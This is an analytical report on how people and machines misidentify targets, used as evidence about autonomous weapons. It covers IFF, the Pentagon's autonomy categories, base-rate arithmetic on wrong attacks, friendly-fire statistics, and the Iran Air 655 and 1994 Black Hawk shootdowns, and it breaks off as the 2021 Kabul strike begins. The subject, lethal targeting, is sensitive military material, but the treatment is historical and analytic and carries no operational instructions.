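# Friendly fire, misidentification and face-recognition errors as evidence about autonomous targeting

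## How targets are misidentified and how errors are counted

In military use, misidentification means mistaking a person, vehicle, aircraft or place for something else when deciding whether to attack. If the people hit belong to the shooter's own side or to an ally, the result is fratricide, or friendly fire. Armed forces try to prevent such mistakes through combat identification, which means classifying what sensors or people detect as friend, enemy, neutral or unknown.

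So far, people have done most of the work of distinguishing targets from non-targets. An autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, would do this alone. What can we learn about such weapons from the identification errors that people and machines have already made?

There is little direct evidence about how autonomous weapons misidentify targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says both that no one has yet fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Whichever claim is right, the usable evidence comes from related cases: soldiers and pilots who fired at the wrong thing, heavily automated air defences such as the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and face recognition, which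 British police have used on busy streets and which a weapon might use to pick out an individual.

A US presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for the new command.

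### From detection to attack

Even an attack that takes a few seconds has several steps, and a different mistake can occur at each. *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress after the Gulf War, lists four: detection, classification, the decision to attack and firing. Tracking and identification are worth counting separately, which makes six.

Detection is noticing that something is there, perhaps a blip on a radar screen or a movement among trees. The obvious error is to overlook an enemy. Overlooking a bystander can be worse. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were casualties. Human error accounted for the vast majority, and it took two forms: decision-makers missed signs that civilians were present,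 or they took civilians for combatants. In the first kind of case the weapon may hit exactly the right target and kill people nobody had noticed. (The analysis starts from incidents with casualties, so it can show how these errors happen but not how often.)

Tracking means following an object over time and distinguishing it from nearby objects. The label can pass to the wrong object when two aircraft cross on a screen, or when a car drives under a bridge and a similar one comes out. Devitt and colleagues list cases of a related human error, in which someone attached intelligence to the wrong location or person.

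Classification is determining what kind of thing a detected object is. A blob in a thermal sight could be a tank or a large warm rock. If it is a vehicle, it could have wheels or tracks, and if it has tracks, it could be a tank or a personnel carrier.

Identification means determining who a target belongs to, and knowing exactly what type of object it is may not help. In the Gulf War, Syrian forces on the American side had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqis, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France. Markings help only if the sensor can show them. A red cross on a hospital roof may not stand out at all to a pilot looking through an infrared sensor.

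The next step is deciding whether to fire. Rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, determine among other things whether to treat an unknown object as a friend or an enemy, so an object correctly classified as unknown can still be wrongly attacked. Fear and recent experience also affect the decision. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that air-defence gunners in training who had just come under simulated attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile, although nobody had taught them to.

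The last step is firing. Weapons do miss and malfunction, but modern ordnance nearly always goes where someone aims it. In the vast majority of fratricides, the error came before firing, when someone aimed at the wrong place.

Because the steps form a chain, correct information at any one of them can stop the attack, so the causes of fratricide are hard to count. In one computer simulation of land combat, fratricide disappeared when the forces had either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect identification devices. Makers of navigation equipment and makers of identification equipment could each truthfully promise to prevent 75 percent of friendly fire, for a total of 150 percent, because some incidents would be counted twice.

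### IFF and the meaning of silence

The best-known identification device is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. An interrogator, usually mounted with a radar, sends a radio query toward an object. If the object carries a working transponder with the right codes, the transponder sends a coded reply, and a mark appears next to the object on the radar operator's screen. The Mark XII, which American aircraft and ships carried in 1993, sent queries at 1.03 gigahertz and replies at 1.09 gigahertz, the same frequencies that civilian air traffic control used.

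Without encryption, an enemy could imitate the reply and pass as a friend, or imitate the query and make friendly aircraft reveal where they are. The Mark XII therefore had an encrypted mode in which the transponder ignored any query that lacked the right code.

A valid reply to an IFF query is good evidence of a friend, but getting no reply is much weaker evidence of what the object is. It may be an enemy, a neutral aircraft with no military transponder, or a friend whose transponder has failed or holds the wrong codes. Jamming can also block the exchange, or the pilot may have turned the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they turned off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a query would give them away. IFF therefore sorts objects only into friends and unknowns, and operators need other evidence,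 such as the type of engine or the frequency of a radar, to find the enemies among the unknowns.

### Who selects the target

Writers on military AI often fail to distinguish between several kinds of system that differ in what the human operator does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive now under revision, has the most widely used definitions, though none is internationally agreed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs them with the more familiar phrases human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

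- **Semi-autonomous weapon** (human in the loop). It engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank the candidates itself, and it may home in on its own after launch. A fire-and-forget missile belongs here.
- **Operator-supervised autonomous weapon** (human on the loop). It selects and engages without waiting for approval, but an operator can watch and break off the engagement. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires.
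- **Autonomous weapon without supervision** (human out of the loop). Nobody intervenes after activation.

The directive classifies supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. A missile launched to look for any tank of a given model, wherever it may be, is therefore autonomous, even if its hardware is identical to that of a non-autonomous one.

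A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. It need not be attached to a weapon. The boundary between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is disputed. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any software that can select and engage targets without a human, not only the drone or munition that carries out the attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing categories, while granting that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

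For evidence about errors, who performed each step matters more than the label. If software takes a bus for a missile launcher and a person approves the strike, an autonomous weapon with the same software could make the same classification error. But the outcome also depends on the human reviewer, whom an autonomous weapon would not have. A case in which a person misread a radar screen is evidence about people and radar screens, and it applies to a machine only to the extent that the machine would have had the same poor information.

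### The two errors and the threshold

A system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets can be wrong in two ways.

| | The object is a target | The object is not a target |
|---|---|---|
| **System declares a target** | Hit | False positive: a wrong attack, if someone or something fires |
| **System declares no target** | False negative: a real target missed | Correct rejection |

Recognition software typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system declares a target. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Better sensors or software can reduce both kinds of error at once.

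Armed forces weighed the risk of missing an enemy against the risk of shooting a friend long before software scored targets. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the US Navy treated an unknown aircraft approaching a carrier in wartime as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least no threat, because a single attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area of Europe would have held fire unless they had positive evidence of an enemy, since an intruder they let past would meet further defences behind them. Shooting down a friend was equally bad in both cases, but letting an enemy through was more dangerous for the carrier.

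### Why a small error rate can mean mostly wrong attacks

Two natural measures show how often a system attacks the wrong thing. The per-encounter error rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of non-targets the system observed. The per-engagement error rate is the number of wrong attacks divided by all attacks. The two rates can differ greatly, depending on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system observes.

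Let N be the number of non-targets observed, f the per-encounter error rate, T the number of real targets, and h the hit rate, the share of real targets that the system correctly declares. Suppose every declaration leads to an attack. The system then makes N·f wrong attacks and T·h right ones on average, so:

**Share of attacks that are wrong = N·f / (N·f + T·h)**

In an invented example, a weapon searches an area with 10,000 vehicles that are not targets and 10 that are. Its per-encounter error rate is 0.1 percent and its hit rate is 90 percent, so it will attack about 10 vehicles wrongly (10,000 × 0.001) and 9 rightly (10 × 0.9). Ten of its 19 attacks, or 53 percent, are wrong.

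The manufacturer could still truthfully call the weapon 99.9 percent accurate. It left alone 99.9 percent of the vehicles it should have left alone, and it sorted 9,999 of the 10,010 vehicles correctly, which also rounds to 99.9 percent. Overall accuracy is a particularly bad guide here because a weapon that never fired would sort 10,000 of the 10,010 correctly and score slightly higher.

The same machine does much better where targets are common. With 1,000 real targets among the 10,000 other vehicles, it makes 900 right attacks for the same 10 wrong ones, so about 1 percent of its attacks are wrong. With the same software and 10 targets among 100,000 other vehicles, about 92 percent of its attacks are wrong. An error rate from a test in which half the objects were targets is therefore a poor guide to the share of wrong attacks in a city, where almost nothing is a target.

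Raising the threshold reduces wrong attacks but lets more real targets escape. If a stricter setting cut f to 0.01 percent and h to 60 percent, the weapon in the first example would make one wrong attack and six right ones, and four of the ten real targets would escape.

The same arithmetic applies when aircraft fail to reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. If 200 friendly aircraft and two enemy aircraft are in the air, and 2 percent of the friendly aircraft have dead transponders, six aircraft will fail to reply, and four of them will be friendly.

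According to the Office of Technology Assessment's study, an identification device that is 90 percent reliable is adequate as a final check added to existing procedures but would be disastrous as a replacement for them. As a replacement, it would have to identify every friend, rather than only the few whom people had already failed to recognise by sight and common sense.

The formula simplifies by treating f as fixed, but f depends on range, weather, enemy deception and which non-targets are present. A farm truck that resembles a rocket launcher is much more likely to cause a false positive than an ordinary car. Counting encounters is also complicated. A sensor that reassesses the same parked truck every minute has sixty chances an hour to misidentify it, but those chances are not independent, because a truck that looks like a launcher at noon will probably still look like one five minutes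 later.

Requiring a person to approve each attack also changes the share of attacks that are wrong. If a reviewer in the first example rejected eight of the ten false positives and approved all nine true ones, 2 of 11 attacks would be wrong instead of 10 of 19. The actual benefit depends on automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Experimenters have tried to measure this bias, which can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong target that the machine proposes or to overlook something it failed to flag.

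Records from real wars seldom come in either of these forms. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. Those 35 deaths equal less than 0.2 percent of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the first comparison more appropriate for a limited war, where the issue is how many lives will be lost to win, and the second for a war between equals, where relative losses help decide who wins. Both figures compare deaths with deaths, so neither is an error rate per encounter. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many friendly vehicles and soldiers American gunners had in their sights and correctly did not fire on.

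## Friendly fire in the 1991 Gulf War and earlier wars

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War. These 107 casualties were 17 percent of the 615 Americans killed or wounded in combat, and the 35 deaths were 24 percent of combat deaths. The total in the Pentagon's final report is two deaths lower, which changes neither percentage. American fire also killed or wounded 22 British soldiers, who are not included in these figures.

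### Tanks, night sights and stray missiles

Most of these casualties came from ground units firing on other ground units, often tanks on armoured vehicles. The Pentagon counted 17 mistaken attacks by ground units and ten by aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991). The ground attacks caused 81 of the 107 American casualties and destroyed 27 tanks and Bradley infantry vehicles, 77 percent of the combat vehicles the Army lost. Twenty-eight of the 35 dead had been in vehicles.

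The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, part of a 1992 newsletter for army trainers, attributes 12 of the Army's own 15 incidents to vehicles firing directly at other vehicles. Eleven of the 12 happened at night. Up to ten happened within 1,500 metres, nearly always in dust, smoke, rain or fog.

American crews had thermal sights, which display heat and were far better than anything the Iraqis had. But a gunner could see and destroy a vehicle well before he could tell whose it was. The Office of Technology Assessment lists this gap between weapon range and reliable identification range among the trends making friendly fire worse, along with faster battles and shells that usually destroy a target with one hit. Gunners therefore decided whether to fire based largely on what they knew, or thought they knew, about where other Americans were.

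In one case two American units were driving in parallel at night, with a low rise and some Iraqi infantry between them. The Iraqis fired rocket-propelled grenades at one unit's infantry vehicles. Tank crews in the other unit mistook the explosions for the muzzle flashes of Iraqi tanks and fired at the American vehicles.

Another unit nearly made the same mistake with American scouts who had gone the wrong way. The unit had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when the scouts' two vehicles appeared, heading the same way as the tanks, and it had heard confirmation over the radio that all friendly forces were behind it. One gunner noticed that the vehicles had hot wheels in the thermal image, as American infantry vehicles do, and called out to hold fire.

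The friendly fire in the Gulf War followed five months of preparation. The Army had handed out more than 7,500 satellite navigation sets and 15,000 infrared beacons, and crews had marked their vehicles with orange panels and luminous Vs. The Pentagon later judged the coalition's measures only marginally effective.

Machines made a few of the errors. At least four HARM missiles, which home in on radar signals, apparently headed for American radars instead of Iraqi ones, killing one Marine and wounding three other Americans. In the case the Office of Technology Assessment describes, the missile lost the Iraqi radar that a person had chosen as its target, searched again for a signal and locked onto an American radar that nobody had chosen. US forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs, so the known errors, which include only strays that came near Americans, were roughly 0.4 percent of launches.

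### Where the 2 percent figure came from

The Gulf War figures shocked people partly because military writers had long put friendly fire at about 2 percent of casualties. Their usual source was *Amicicide*, in which Shrader (1982) collected 269 incidents, mostly from the Second World War and Vietnam, with nearly 4,000 casualties in total. He drew on official histories, unit records and a questionnaire to officers at the Army's staff college, and concluded that friendly fire accounts for "something less than 2 percent of all casualties in battle".

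A collection of incidents cannot produce a percentage, because nobody knows how many incidents are missing from it. Shrader's 2 percent is based on a few other figures. Alexandre Percin, a French general, had blamed French artillery for 75,000 of France's 4.9 million casualties in the First World War, or 1.5 percent. Friendly fire accounted for two of the first hundred Americans wounded in Korea. Army statisticians attributed 1.9 percent of the wounded in Korea to accidents with their own side's weapons, and 2.85 percent of hostile deaths in Southeast Asia to "misadventure". Shrader did not know exactly what either category contained, and he called the data "slim and slippery".

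Sa'adah (1992), in *Friendly Fire*, traced Percin's figure of 75,000 to a 1915 survey of rear hospitals, which had found that French guns caused 2.2 percent of the artillery wounds there. Percin applied that share to all French artillery casualties of the war. He thought it was "certainly far below reality" but used it because all sides in a bitter argument would accept it. An American infantry textbook then repeated the 75,000 without his warning, and his deliberate minimum for artillery came to be used as support for an estimate covering all weapons. Shrader later told a reporter that his own figure "wasn't by any means scientifically derived", though he had also defended it in print as a good working order of magnitude.

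### What the doctors found

The alternative is to start with the casualties and find out who shot each one. Sa'adah, an army doctor, found a few surveys that had done this and recalculated their results under the Army's newer definition of fratricide, which leaves out accidents such as a gun going off during cleaning.

| Survey | Casualties examined | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalions, New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 14% |
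| Two divisions, Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 12% |
| Autopsies from the Bougainville fighting | 91 | 24% |
| Army units, Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 11% from four weapon types |

One battalion surgeon, James Hopkins, who was interested in body armour, carried out the New Georgia and Burma survey. The dead and wounded passed through his aid station, and he interviewed survivors about how each man was hit. The Bougainville team also had X-rays, recovered bullets and autopsies. In Vietnam the researchers recorded the weapon that caused each wound, and Sa'adah identified four of these weapons as almost certainly American: the M16 rifle, the M79 grenade launcher, the Claymore mine and artillery.

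Steinweg's *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, a 1994 study for the Army War College, added some smaller data sets. A doctor in the First World War logged 82 casualties and attributed at least eight to friendly fire. In Panama in 1989, friendly fire killed three of the 23 Americans who died in action. Steinweg concluded that the rate had been consistently 10 to 15 percent for most of the century. The Office of Technology Assessment, using many of the same surveys, thought 15 to 20 percent might be normal.

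"Consistent" is probably too strong. The Second World War surveys all come from jungle fighting against Japan, and two of them drew partly on the same division. The Vietnam figure assumes that the enemy seldom used captured American weapons. In a companion study of 11 men killed by M16 bullets, investigators attributed four deaths to friendly fire and one to an enemy sniper, while the other six were unclear. Sa'adah's 11 percent, however, omits every grenade and mortar wound, because nobody could tell which side had caused them. Estimates from Europe are no lower. The Dupuy Institute's *A Friendly Fire Discussion* quotes a Canadian study of shell fragments from one 1945 operation, which attributed 7 to 21 percent of Allied casualties to friendly artillery alone.

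So 2 percent is almost certainly wrong as a general figure, and 10 percent or more is plausible for ground fighting. Nobody has a sample that would justify a more exact estimate.

Ordinary records missed most friendly fire. Casualty forms had no proper place to record it, and clerks compiled the totals far from the fighting. In Korea, the punch cards recorded a bullet or a fragment but not who had fired it. Commanders also worried about their reputations, morale and the honours due to the dead. Often neither those firing nor those hit knew that it was friendly fire. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in 1942, the crew of the American cruiser *Atlanta* found 19 shell holes stained with green dye, the colour that another American cruiser, the *San Francisco*, used to mark its own splashes. In 1991, depleted uranium helped investigators identify friendly fire because only American tanks fired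 it and it left traces on whatever it hit. Better detection therefore explains some of the apparent rise in friendly fire in the Gulf War.

Even the Gulf count of 107 may be too low. Investigators looked for friendly fire where something seemed suspicious and did not check the origin of every wound, so Sa'adah treats the figure as a minimum.

### The choice of denominator

Friendly fire's share of casualties depends on how many the enemy inflicts as much as on one's own mistakes. Friendly fire caused 107 of the 615 American casualties, or 17 percent, and the Iraqis and other causes accounted for the other 508. If those 508 had been ten times higher and the Americans had made the same errors, friendly fire would have caused 107 of 5,187 casualties, or 2 percent. The extreme case is Kiska, an Aleutian island that 35,000 American and Canadian troops invaded in fog in August 1943. By Steinweg's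 account, they fought for a day and suffered 28 dead and 50 wounded, all from friendly fire, because the Japanese had already left.

The Center for Army Lessons Learned wanted a different calculation. It proposed dividing friendly-fire casualties by all "effective friendly engagements", which it defined as every casualty, enemy or friendly, that American forces inflicted. With its conservative figure of 20,000 enemy casualties, that gives:

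**107 / (20,000 + 107) = 0.53 percent**

This is closer to a per-engagement error rate. It also makes the problem almost disappear, in several questionable ways.

The figure of 20,000 is a guess. The lessons-learned centre uses it for enemy casualties, while the Office of Technology Assessment uses it for enemy dead. With 100,000 enemy casualties, the rate would fall to 0.11 percent even if Americans had aimed no more carefully. The total also includes soldiers whom aircraft bombed far behind the lines, where there were no Americans to hit by mistake. Steinweg objected that an Iraqi 200 miles to the rear was never a target for American ground troops and should not lower their rate. The rate is also based on casualties rather than engagements, so one bomb that kills 50 men counts as 50 correct decisions.

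The numerator is also too small because it omits the British casualties, which would raise the rate to 0.64 percent, and all civilians. Sa'adah rejected such denominators because no one could complete them, and called them "machines for the perpetual generation of dishonest reports".

Army training centres provide better data because they can record who fires at whom. At the National Training Center in California, vehicles fire coded lasers and a computer matches each shot to its target. For 1986 to 1990, the lessons-learned centre reports that as many as 10.9 percent of attempted direct-fire engagements, under some conditions, were against friends. Steinweg gives an average of 11 percent across all mission types, ranging from 5.6 percent when defending to 25.4 percent in a deliberate attack. About 5 percent of the hits and kills the computer registered were on friends. An earlier RAND study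 of 83 mock battles there found that friendly direct fire accounted for at least 1 percent of the vehicles the visiting units lost. Those units usually faced an excellent resident opponent that destroyed a great many of their vehicles, which kept the percentage down.

The training data only loosely support Steinweg's figure of 10 to 15 percent, though he took them as confirmation. The 11 percent figure is a share of shots, and the only training figure with the same denominator as his medical surveys, from the Joint Readiness Training Center, is about 7 percent.

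### Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine

During the invasion of Iraq, from 21 March to 30 April 2003, the friendly-fire rate looked similar to that of 1991. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, list 19 friendly-fire deaths among 139 American dead (14 percent) and six among 33 British dead (18 percent). Those totals include accidents. Among deaths from enemy action and friendly fire alone, the shares rise to 19 of 109 (17 percent) and six of 14 (43 percent). Because friendly fire killed only six British personnel, one incident more or less would change the British percentage a great deal.

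Two of the six died near Basra in a case that resembled those in the earlier war. A British tank commander saw hot spots that he took for enemy soldiers and got permission to fire. His second shot hit another British tank. The inquiry found that his map orientation, gun position indicator and laser range finder were inaccurate, and that accurate plotting would have shown that the target was on the friendly side of a canal.

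The official rate for the years that followed is far lower. Salon's *Is the Army lying about friendly fire deaths?* (2009) gives Army figures of 24 friendly fire deaths among 3,059 soldiers' deaths in Iraq (0.8 percent) and six among 484 in Afghanistan (1.2 percent). Secrecy News (2010) summarises an Army laboratory study that found the same total of 30 soldiers killed by friendly fire between September 2001 and March 2008. StrategyPage (2010) puts the number of incidents at 55. These reports probably cover the same deaths and don't independently confirm each other.

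Part of the fall in the official friendly-fire rate may be real. Newsweek's *At War the Military's Fight Against Friendly Fire* cites analysts who thought ambushes and roadside bombs led to fewer such mistakes than large manoeuvres, and it also credits onboard maps of friendly positions. Roadside bombs also raise the enemy's share of deaths without giving anyone a target to misidentify. But two military historians told Salon they did not believe the numbers, and the Army had first blamed the enemy for several deaths it later attributed to friendly fire, including the football player Pat Tillman's. The official rate is best read as a lower bound for one service in one kind of war.

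The 1991 Gulf War would be a poor guide to friendly fire in Ukraine, where two large armies fight with massed artillery and drones and often use the same Soviet-designed vehicles. Christopher Lawrence, a military historian who heads the Dupuy Institute, wrote in December 2025 that he knew of no definitive study of friendly-fire casualties since the Second World War.

### A human baseline for machines

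None of the casualty percentages is comparable to a recognition system's error rate. They depend partly on how many casualties the enemy inflicted, and they cover only one kind of wrong target, friendly troops. A weapon searching a town would mostly encounter civilians, and these records contain nothing about them.

Fratricide totals also mix recognition errors with other failures. Of the 58 ground incidents Shrader analysed, misidentification was the main cause in 15 and poor coordination between units in 26, though misidentification played some part in many of the others. A machine that recognised vehicles perfectly would still shell its own side if someone gave it the wrong coordinates. A machine might also misread thermal images more often than gunners do, yet have a lower fratricide total because it never got lost.

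The training-centre result, roughly 5 percent of hits or 11 percent of shots, is the closest thing to a human per-engagement error rate in ground combat. It comes from tank crews using lasers in one desert, with no fear of death and no civilians present. The rate also varied more than fourfold with the mission, so anyone claiming that a weapon "beats humans" would have to specify the task. Real combat rarely provides enough data to calculate such a rate, although 2 of the 11 engagements counted for Patriot batteries in 2003 were wrong.

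The history is more useful as evidence that these mistakes are not rare among people. After months of preparation, well-trained crews with the best sights available still caused a sixth of their army's casualties by shooting their own side. Requiring a machine to make no errors would be stricter than anything armies have achieved with people. Whether the human error rate is an acceptable standard is a separate question, and a difficult one because nobody has measured how often soldiers shoot civilians by mistake.

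## Human misidentification: Iran Air 655, the 1994 Black Hawks and Kabul

Casualty surveys give a rough idea of how often armies hit their own side, but not of how a trained person becomes certain of something false. Investigations of single attacks are better for that. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, in 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters, and in 2021 an American drone killed an Afghan aid worker and nine members of his family. In each case, people made the identification, not an automatic classifier.

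### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the plane for an F-14 fighter. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's memories with a recording made by the ship's Aegis combat system. The recording included what the ship's radar and IFF equipment received and which buttons the operators pressed.

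The *Vincennes* was in the middle of a gunfight at the time. Iranian gunboats had fired at its helicopter, one of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books fell off desks in the control room. The crew also had reason to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had attacked another American warship, the *Stark*, by mistake and killed 37 sailors. New rules after that attack stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at.

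| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:43 | The *Vincennes* opens fire on the gunboats. |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late. The ship's radar picks it up 47 nautical miles away. An operator enters it as "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:49 | The ship begins sending radio warnings. |
| 06:50 | The identification supervisor sees a military IFF code and announces a possible F-14. |
| 06:51 | The *Vincennes* tells its superior commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees but wants a warning first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
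| 06:52 | The aircraft reaches 20 miles. The captain holds fire. |
| 06:53 | Late in this minute, a crew member starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54 | The captain turns the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship. |

Captain Will Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. His crew's reports to him in that time differed a good deal from what was on the tapes.

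| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by crew members |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, the mode civil aircraft use, code 6760 throughout | Mode II, a military mode, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing: about 11,000 feet at 15 miles, 12,950 at launch | Descending, and at 7,800 feet in the ship's later written report |
| Speed | 380 to 385 knots | 445 knots |
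| Path | Inside its airway, about three miles from the centre line | Leaving the airway for an attack position |

The false IFF reading probably came from a real signal. When the airliner took off, the supervisor selected it on his console, which pointed his IFF readout at the area around the airfield. The readout did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he did not move it for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered his query, and he would then have attributed its reply to the airliner.

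The reports that the aircraft was descending are harder to explain, because the consoles showed it climbing. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who attributed the reports to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening may unconsciously discard data that don't fit. The man reporting the descent was convinced he was watching an F-14. He repeated his warnings whenever the voice circuit was free, so that nobody would forget the aircraft during the gunfight, and toward the end he was reportedly yelling.

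Fogarty thought it entirely possible that the man had instead mixed up the columns for range and altitude, or had read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners had taken it for altitude. Scenario fulfilment is therefore plausible but not established. Several crew members also misremembered the aircraft's altitude. They recalled it at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired, but the tapes show it passing that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell to the sea.

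Nobody corrected the false reports, whatever their cause. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the true altitude on his console but passed on what he heard. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The large screens that Rogers used could not display altitude. Three other crew members also believed the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, and that officer's inexperienced replacement provided little check on the reports.

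The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the American commander for the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and wanted to censure the officer who passed it on. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The secretary of defense ordered the censure withdrawn. Fogarty himself thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

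Eighteen miles away, the captain of the frigate *Sides* judged the same aircraft to be no threat. It would not pass close to his ship, it was giving off no fighter radar signals, and he didn't think an F-14 could do much damage to a ship. Two of his crew had already identified it as a regular airline flight. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not flying toward him.

### The Black Hawks

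After the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone, killing all 26 people aboard. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, corrects the Air Force's accident report on several points.

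The F-15s were there to search the zone before other coalition aircraft entered it, and their pilots did not know that the helicopters were already inside. When their radar picked up two slow contacts, the pilots sent IFF queries in two modes. In an encrypted mode, the lead pilot got a friendly reply that lasted about a second, then nothing on two more attempts. His wingman tried once and got nothing. On the day of the attack, the lead pilot reported the friendly reply as positive. Nine days later, he attributed it to an "anomaly" in the system.

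No one knows why the other queries failed. The general who led the accident board blamed the failure in the unencrypted mode on the helicopters, which were using a code meant for flights outside the zone. GAO rejected this because, with the settings the lead pilot described, his equipment should have displayed a reply on at least two attempts, whatever the code. Laboratory tests of the fighters' equipment found no fault that would explain the failure. At the time of the queries, an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other planes, was receiving friendly replies from the same helicopters.

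The pilots then went down to look. The lead pilot's visual check lasted three to four seconds, and the wingman's lasted two to three, from farther away. Both flew too fast, too high and too far from the helicopters to make out their markings. A Black Hawk with fuel tanks on its stub wings looks somewhat like a Hind, a Soviet-designed helicopter that carries weapons in the same place. Neither pilot had had adequate recent training in telling aircraft apart. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag but assumed that the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq.

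The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Hinds, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later explained that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, so only the lead had identified them as Hinds. The accident board thought the lead could reasonably have taken the answer as a second identification. A military judge who reviewed the charges against the wingman thought the lead had probably announced the attack before hearing the answer.

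The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, and nobody told them about the Black Hawks. According to the board president's opinion, which GAO reprints, at least four people aboard the AWACS had access to electronic information showing friendly aircraft near those contacts. The board found no evidence that the controllers had noticed it. They did not routinely follow the helicopters and did not regard them as part of the air operation. Their commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. The helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the exchange.

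The airborne command element, an officer aboard the AWACS, had authority to stop the attack. He was listening, but he thought the pilots were still only identifying the helicopters, and he was surprised by how quickly they acted. About a week earlier, a colleague in the same job had called off another F-15 intercept. The pilots at first ignored him, and that evening some of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The operation's commander suspected that rivalry with F-16 pilots had also made the F-15 pilots hurry, since two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. The helicopters gave them no reason to hurry. According to the officer directing the mission that day, the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and returned before the helicopters left the zone.

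Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational scholar, described the Black Hawk shootdown as a case of "practical drift" in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). Planners write rules for units that depend closely on one another. During quiet months, each unit adapts the rules to its own work but assumes that the others still follow the original ones. Nothing goes wrong at first, because the units seldom need each other. When they do, their practices no longer match.

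Much of what GAO found matches this description. Fighters were supposed to enter the zone first, but the helicopters were already there. Black Hawk pilots routinely kept the wrong IFF code, and nobody told them it was wrong. The daily flight schedule listed the helicopters "as required" instead of giving times. Each habit was convenient for the people who had it, but together these habits removed several of the checks that others relied on.

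Drift, in which people slowly forget a rule, is a less convincing explanation for the pilots' haste, because they ignored a recent reminder. The written rules required them to report an intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, and after the dispute a week earlier their superiors had repeated that this officer's word was final. Snook also developed his theory by looking back at an accident. Other operations may drift just as far but go unstudied because they don't shoot anyone down.

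### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, a US drone fired at a white Toyota Corolla belonging to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine others. CIVIC, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, lists seven children among the dead, the youngest aged two.

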